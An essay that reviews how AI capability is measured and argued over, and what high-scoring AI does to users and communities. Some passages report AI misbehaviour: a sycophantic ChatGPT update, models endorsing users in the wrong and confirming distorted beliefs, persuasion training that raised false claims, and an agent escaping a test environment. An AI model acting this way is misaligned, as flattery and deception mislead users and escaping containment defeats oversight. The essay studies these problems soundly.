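Companies and researchers can't count an AI system's capabilities directly, as a platform counts clicks and minutes, so they estimate them from its performance on tests. There are several ways to turn the results into one number, and each leaves out something different.

### How test scores become one number

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many AI models, and the score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. One well-known benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent on it, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025. A model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

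A benchmark can therefore separate models only while they are neither hopeless at it nor close to perfect. The research group Epoch AI gets round this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. In the method set out by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, each model m has a single ability, C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

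score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. GPT-4o, with an estimated ability of 1.77, would score 39 percent on it, and GPT-5, with 2.65, would score 79 percent.

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then estimated the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The estimated abilities can be used to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI keeps an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154 on that scale in November 2025.

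Ho and colleagues accept that treating ability as a single quantity is a simplification, since two models with the same index can be good at different things. The index also leaves out whatever the benchmarks don't test. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks are rarely designed to capture the complexity of real work.

### Time horizons and perplexity

The evaluation group METR measures capability in hours of human work. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits an S-shaped curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new, harder set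 of tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks of that length. The horizon also depends on whom METR timed. On some tasks taken from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the outside professionals it had hired to set the times.

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. Companies train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. In *reinforcement learning*, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the training process rewards good results. Perplexity depends only on the first stage. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to the n tokens that actually came next in a text, then

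log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower figure is better. A model that gave every correct token a 50 percent chance would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

Companies rarely publish these figures, but Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

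*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model with lower (better) perplexity does not always give more correct answers. Suppose one model gets 80 percent of yes-or-no questions right and is always 70 percent confident. Its log-perplexity is 0.53. Another gets 85 percent right but is always 99 percent confident. It makes fewer mistakes, but its log-perplexity is worse, at 0.70, because confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

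### Scales without natural units

These measures usually rank two models in the same order, but they differ widely on how large the gap is. The table compares GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, with o3, a 2025 model that had much more reinforcement learning. The capability scores of 127 and 149 come from Anthropic, a rival company. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports these scores and the perplexity comparison. The time horizons are predictions from the two models' abilities, using Ho and colleagues' formula.

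| Scale | GPT-4o | o3 | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' ability | 1.77 | 2.51 | 42 percent |
| Anthropic's capability score | 127 | 149 | 17 percent |
| Predicted time horizon | 7 minutes | 108 minutes | 15 times |
| Log-perplexity | Roughly equal | Roughly equal | Almost none |

The percentages in the first two rows are meaningless because those scales have no true zero. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, but adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would fit the data equally well. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

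Even the gaps between scores depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Under the S-shaped curve, a rise from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 1 represents the same gain in ability as a rise from 88 to 95 percent. A different curve might fit the scores about as well but make one of those gains larger than the other.

A time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, but an hour of human work is not a unit of capability. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If each minute counted equally, that upgrade would be a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. Measured in doublings, the increase is 1.3. Progress looks explosive in minutes and steady in doublings, and neither scale is wrong.

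Perplexity has a natural scale as a measure of prediction, but it is hard to translate into anything people care about. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. The sevenfold acceleration may therefore matter more or less than it appears to. It may also be partly an artefact of the test sample, which OpenAI admits is small.

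### How a score wears out

A benchmark that companies compete on tends to lose its value before models have mastered the skill it is meant to measure. One reason is that companies can choose which results to publish. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a ranking of models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

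The winner's score is likely to be inflated, as with the highest-scoring teaching scheme that the school district chose. If the 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. A company that submitted only one version would not get this advantage. The site's operators disputed parts of the study, but a published rank means less if readers don't know how many attempts it took.

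Two other problems made SWE-bench Verified less useful. The benchmark tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, and counts a fix as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These problems matter most near the top of the scale, where models have few points left to gain legitimately. A model that passes a test that rejects correct solutions may have remembered the expected one.

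Researchers respond by writing harder benchmarks, which keeps the measure usable but can change what it measures. Many benchmarks released since 2024 cover maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the abilities that companies were training hardest at the time. An index built from them will give more weight to those abilities. If a model's other skills stagnate and nobody writes a test for them, the index will still keep rising.

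### Solving mathematical problems and understanding them

Mathematics ought to be the best case for measuring capability by results, because a proof is either valid or not, and a program called Lean can check every step. AI has done exceptionally well on this measure over the past year. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

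On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 percent of these were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. Only 21 percent were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with one exception, so most of the results required an argument covering every case.

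The best-known objection came a month before that release. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize, in 88 hours. According to 智东西's *陶哲轩、邓煜等菲尔兹奖得主“开炮* (2026), a Chinese news report, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had published a breakthrough on the same equations only hours earlier, and they accused OpenAI of acting prematurely. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, issued a declaration, which Tao published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

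The Fields medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems and could speed up real mathematical research, but they object to using solved problems as a benchmark. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (刘, 2026) reports that they regard solving a problem as a tool and a proxy for the main aim, conceptual understanding. Famous problems served as landmarks because a solution usually meant that somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed the idea in talks, simplified it and eventually taught it to students, a process that sometimes took decades.

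AI can decouple the number of solved problems from how much mathematicians understand. When a person proved a theorem, at least one person understood why it was true, so the count was a fair sign of understanding. A machine can produce a valid proof that nobody has yet understood, and the count still rises. The medallists also say that companies have rushed to announce some solutions without properly writing them up, identifying the new ideas or crediting earlier work. OpenAI's October release included the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its results, which makes it harder to learn how the model found the rest.

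More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but some mathematicians disagree with it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that its meaning has always changed. Mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation and later computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in much the same way.

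The proofs are also valuable in themselves. A theorem stays proved, so people can study it later, whereas a herd slaughtered to meet a meat target is gone. Some of the proofs contain real ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that OpenAI's model used one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field, to solve two problems that he considered as far apart as they could be. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

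The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he argues in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that progress in mathematics eventually leads to advances in science and technology. He has no doubt that if the right people understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they would do new things with them, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are content to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

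A large supply of proofs can coexist with a deep understanding of them, unless the supply drives away the people who would learn to understand them. Mathematicians set problems for students partly to train them, and the medallists fear that this training will disappear if the answers are always available. Even if new solutions keep arriving, it takes many years to build up a group of people who can follow a hard proof.

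There is early evidence that mathematics is at risk of losing early-career researchers. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before OpenAI's October release. They were reporting expectations, not actual departures, and the most worried researchers may have been the most likely to reply. Still, a count of solved problems would not show the loss even if all these researchers left.

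### Should one number limit AI?

In late 2026 the largest AI companies began to argue about using a measure of capability to slow AI development. Pachocki proposed that they agree on *common limits*, based on perplexity and other measurements, which no company would cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

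The main argument for perplexity is that a benchmark can reveal only an ability that someone thought to test. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mostly from better prediction, and that other AI techniques mainly make use of it. If he is right, lower perplexity could be a sign of abilities that no benchmark covers yet.

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They described perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

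Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own figures. He calls pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool, but thinks it would make a poor limit by itself, mainly because it doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A Chinese report on the reply, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, but its capability score was 137 and o3's was 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

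OpenAI's recent history supports Kaplan's point. Mowshowitz observes that perplexity hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. For much of that time, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast as before, and this acceleration roughly coincided with growing use of reinforcement learning. Anyone who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025.

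Kaplan also expects companies to game the limit. Companies now aim for the lowest loss they can get because it helps them make a good model, but a limit would give them a reason to report a high one. He argues that they could change their training to raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

The way a model divides text into tokens distorts comparisons between models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, if a model's total surprise over a passage is 70 and it splits the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.70. Another model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 140 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.50. A company near the limit could use larger tokens to raise its perplexity per token and seem further from the limit. Dividing by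 the number of characters instead would remove this loophole.

Even if every loophole in the measure were closed, the companies could still put more effort into reinforcement learning. This is the multitask problem in reverse, because penalising the measured activity shifts effort to the unmeasured one. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning the riskier of the two. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments to train its models, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

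Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also mentioned other measurements, so the two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around. Perplexity is easy to compute and does not depend on anyone's choice of test questions, so it would be useful alongside other measures even if it can't replace them.

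### Is capability really the target?

Soviet factories had to meet a plan, and social media feeds rank posts by an engagement formula. AI companies have no single published target, and they track revenue, cost and safety as well as capability, so capability may not guide their decisions in the same way.

The way AI companies compete suggests that it does. OpenAI put 10,000 agents on one famous problem and announced the answer within hours of a rival result, and Meta tried 27 versions of a model on a public leaderboard. The companies' arguments for common rules also suggest it. OpenAI says that without such rules a cautious company would be left behind, and 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. A company has an interest in blaming its rivals for its own speed, but the employees had less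 to gain from making this argument.

The strongest evidence on the other side is that OpenAI gave up some capability for safety. Constantin reports that in September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the company said this came "at a real competitive cost". By publishing its perplexity figures, OpenAI also revealed its progress to competitors. These companies also care about cost. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the October results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, which is too little to run thousands of agents per problem.

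The companies also don't all pursue the same capability. Ho and colleagues compared models' scores with the scores their formula predicted. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on coding and worse on a test that combines images and text, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. They probably do so because they serve different customers, in which case capability is partly a proxy for revenue.

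A system can have several aims and still be dominated by one, as the Soviet output plan showed. The test is which aim gives way when two conflict. In September the company put safety ahead of capability, but only after an agent had escaped, and it treated safety as a limit on how it could pursue capability rather than as something to maximise. Such a limit protects only what someone has thought to include. Neither the target nor the limit includes human understanding of mathematics, which is the medallists' concern.

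## What does AI that scores well do to people and groups?

Capability scores don't measure what happens to the people who use an AI system. Companies collect some evidence about users, mainly by asking whether they liked an answer. That evidence has blind spots too. In April 2025, one of them led OpenAI to release a version of ChatGPT that it withdrew within days.

### Flattery that users liked

The update changed GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and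 thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The main signal may still have scored candid answers higher. But giving more weight to approval can change which answer ranks first even if the individual scores stay the same, as with the weights in Facebook's feed.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much, so its only evidence against the good results was the testers' impressions, and it released the new version. It later wrote that the testers had noticed "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics". This is the company's early account of its own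 mistake, and the release combined several changes, so we can't tell from it how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

Controlled experiments give better evidence of how flattery affects people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, yet the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51 percent of cases.

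Researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. Compared with those whose chatbot disapproved, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

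Nobody knows who was right in those real conflicts, so some of the people who became more confident may have been justified. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes that Reddit users had already judged against them. The effects were larger there, and participants' belief that they were right rose by 43 to 62 percent. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its influence.

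Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more willing to apologise. The experiments also recorded people's intentions straight after one exchange, and those intentions may fade.

### How often people lose agency

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for similar harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition is narrower than gradual disempowerment, the argument that people could lose influence over whole institutions as AI takes over their roles.

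A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. A conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot. Another Claude model rated this potential on a scale from none to severe. Over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations | Roughly |
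|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

People in the last group typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up around 40 percent of all use. Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 percent would mean 76,000 of them daily.

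Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. That share fell well below average when people had acted against their values, probably because many of them said they regretted it. It stayed above average when people had adopted a false belief. User ratings can therefore reveal harms that users notice, but not those they mistake for help.

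These ratings don't show that people would have disliked a franker answer, and the people who leave ratings may not be typical. The ratings also don't show that Anthropic's training rewards disempowering answers. To test this, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into giving such answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then picked the best using one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training. Choosing from more candidates didn't change the share of disempowering answers much, so this preference model did little to encourage or prevent them.

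### Do models give everyone the same ideas?

A model can give each user a good answer and still reduce the variety of ideas in circulation, because millions of people use the same few models. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They compared the answers by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated texts score near 0.

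In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced exactly the same sentence.

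Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison is too easy because any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of same-request pairs did, two to three times as many, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared.

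The critics still found a lot of repetition in their own data. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers mentioned a river. Among answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86, which is less variety than two equally popular metaphors would give. Asking the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery made the most common idea on each topic less dominant, but did not reliably increase the number of different ideas.

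People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so human answers might also be alike, but neither study measured how varied they would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The claim that similarity between models will make human thinking more uniform is therefore a prediction, though the similarity itself has been measured.

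### Answers that never become public

Question-and-answer sites provide a more direct measure of lost information. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by about 25 percent relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time.

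The programmers who left Stack Overflow had presumably found a quicker way to get help, so each may have been better off. But anyone who later has the same problem can read an answer on Stack Overflow, and companies can use it to train AI, while an answer in a private chat helps one person. The fall in posts has been measured, but it is harder to establish whether programmers as a group now know less, because many of the missing questions may have been ones the site had already answered.

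*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, presents an economic model of how good AI advice could affect what a community knows. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which the community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who work something out for themselves learn about their own situation and also add a little to the general knowledge. An AI that gives good personal advice saves them that effort, so their decisions improve at first, but the general knowledge stops growing.

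Suppose, for simplicity, that a community forgets a tenth of its general knowledge each year and replaces it through its own efforts, which keeps the stock at 100. If AI advice halves those efforts, the stock falls to about 67 after ten years and eventually settles at 50. The stock can fall further in the economists' model, because general knowledge makes personal effort more worthwhile. As the stock shrinks, people have less reason to make an effort, so it shrinks again. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back on effort, general knowledge can disappear altogether. This is a prediction under those assumptions, and no one has observed such a collapse.

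Another model, in *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026), predicts that AI's effect on how well voters understand policy will depend on which work it takes over. Bonomi assumes that people understand public policy partly through their jobs. At a port, a customs specialist knows about inspections, while a coordinator knows how inspections, berths and railways fit together and is better placed to judge a plan to expand the port. If AI takes over specialist tasks, more people will work as coordinators, and voters will understand complex policies better on average. If it takes over coordination, voters will understand those policies less well. Companies may automate coordination even for a small gain in output, because employers don't pay employees for being well-informed voters. Bonomi reports surveys in which people know more about policies related to their work, but these don't test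 the prediction about AI.

### Winning customers by misleading them

AI companies may also come to train models on sales or votes. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. Moloch is a nickname for competition that leaves all the competitors worse off. Each model wrote two versions of a sales pitch for a real product, a campaign statement for a real candidate or a social media post about real news. Another language model played twenty people, who each chose the version they preferred, and training then made the first model more likely to write like the winning version.

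The table gives results for the version of this training that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. The second column shows how far a trained model's win rate against the same model before this training rose above 50 percent. The other columns show how often a separate AI judge found misleading product claims or false information.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading or false before | Misleading or false after |
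|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The researchers also looked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both models, these problems and the false claims became more common in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. In the one exception, which was large, Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more often, so a model can sometimes gain attention without inventing facts.

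After training, the share of Qwen's social media posts that were false rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, which is the 189 percent increase that is the study's most striking figure. Most of the trained models' output was still accurate. In sales, training Llama added about three misleading pitches per thousand. Real people also preferred its new pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, but nobody tested whether they would have minded the false claims.

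When several sellers use AI that exaggerates, they face a coordination problem. A seller whose AI stays accurate loses a few customers to rivals whose AI exaggerates, which gives every seller a reason to exaggerate. Once they all do, none has an advantage, and buyers can no longer rely on what any of them say. El and Zou did not simulate this second step, so the "race to the bottom" they warn about is still a prediction.

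### One agent each or one for everybody

AI agents can also fail a group without deceiving anyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five advanced models in 77 scenarios where several users' requests competed for a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The models could easily handle each request on its own. In one arrangement, a single agent served all the users. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another.

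The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5. The clinic figures come from scenarios in which each patient's details arrived over several calls.

| What the users shared | What counted as success | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of work done, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
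| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. An agent told the others about the request in at least 94 percent of the team cases, but in a third to a half of them, the agent that placed the order did so before the message reached it. In the computing budget setting, larger teams did less. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

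Paliskara and colleagues also found simple remedies. Clear instructions raised the clinic team's success rate from 71 to 95 percent across all scenarios, above the single agent's 84 percent. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages made 73 percent of Opus 5's failed group bookings succeed, compared with 46 percent when they were just run again. These remedies need someone with authority over all the agents, as in a clinic, and there may be no such person when people's agents meet on the open internet.

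Similar agents can also waste capacity as a group. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between two services, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. Suppose each agent picks the larger service seven times out of nine. If all nine always make the same choice, they finish about 5.1 jobs on average. If they choose independently, they finish about 7.4. As with the ten people checking a document, testing one agent at a time would not reveal the difference. In the paper's experiment, groups wasted less capacity when their agents were given different random numbers instead of the same one. With two of the models, this happened with little change in how often agents chose each service.

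People seem to avoid some of this waste because they respond to the same information in different ways. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that in a simulated traffic problem, 129 of 240 human participants averaged under 60 minutes per journey after a shared warning, while none of the AI agents did. But with only a tip and no warning, groups of the same model split fairly evenly between the roads.

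### Is capability itself the cause?

Some of these harms come from training on approval or sales, and companies can reduce them by changing what they reward. OpenAI removed the worst of the flattery by reverting to an earlier version of the model. The failures in *Worse Together* came mainly from how the agents were organised, which is why new instructions and a rule about reading messages helped so much.

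Stack Overflow, by contrast, lost activity because people got useful answers from AI instead of asking one another, so a more honest or less flattering model would not bring them back. The same seems true of decomp.dev, a site for hobbyists who rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. This used to take teams of volunteers years, but AI agents are well suited to it because a computer can check their work against the original game. In October 2026 the site announced that it was closing and, according to 404 Media, blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work. A count of rebuilt games would show only progress. However, this is one site's explanation of its own closure, and some hobbyists may care more about having the games than about rebuilding them together.

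The same AI model can harm learning or leave it unharmed, depending on how it gives help. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, who had different kinds of help while they practised maths. Students using an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 solved 48 percent more practice problems than those with no AI, but did 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers. Their practice scores rose by 127 percent, and their exam results were about the same as those of students who had practised without AI.

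A carefully designed AI tutor can also improve learning. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from such a tutor as from a well-taught class, and in less time. The study covered 194 students and two lessons, so it can't show what years of such tutoring would do.

AI can also improve people's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against the theory with evidence. They reported that belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and that the effect lasted at least two months. In the worst of the Claude conversations, people asked Claude to confirm similar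 beliefs, and it did.

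## How far does the comparison between the three cases hold?

Central planners, social media companies and AI developers have each pursued a number that left out things people cared about. That resemblance doesn't prove that the cases share a cause, or that a remedy from one would work in another.

| | Central planning | Social media | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the number | Party leaders and planners | Each company | Companies and outside evaluators, with no single official target |
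| What it counts | Output, by value or weight | Clicks, replies, shares and viewing time | Performance on tests |
| Who does the optimising | Factory managers and local officials | Ranking systems and the people who write posts | Researchers, training software and AI agents |
| How fast feedback on the number comes | Months to a year | Days | Hours to weeks |
| Who can leave | Hardly anyone | Any user, often at a social cost | Customers, but not people affected by others' use |
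| Who can report a loss | Insiders, at great personal risk | Users, staff and researchers | Users, staff and researchers |
| What has corrected the course | Leaders, after heavy losses | Staff, courts and regulators | Companies, after complaints or accidents |

Soviet managers often held back output because a good year would raise the next year's target, a problem known as the ratchet effect. Ranking software compares a large number of posts for every user and does not hold back engagement in this way. Optimisation pressure is therefore much greater on a platform than it was in a Soviet factory, although an engineer who misses a target has far less to fear than a Soviet official did. Like ranking software, AI training searches a huge range of possibilities automatically.

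Fast feedback helps a company undo a mistake it can see. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT within days, whereas Chinese grain quotas stayed in place through more than a year of famine. But the fast feedback is about the target, and a company can still take years to learn about damage to things the target leaves out. If it changes its feed every week, it will have made about fifty changes before a yearly survey reveals a problem, and it may not know which one to reverse.

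A Chinese peasant in 1959 could neither move away nor safely complain. Social media users can leave a platform or complain about it safely, even if it is hard to leave when others stay. Some of the people affected by AI don't use it, so they have nothing to leave. For example, a programmer who has never used a chatbot still loses the answers that other people no longer post on Stack Overflow.

### Is there one mechanism?

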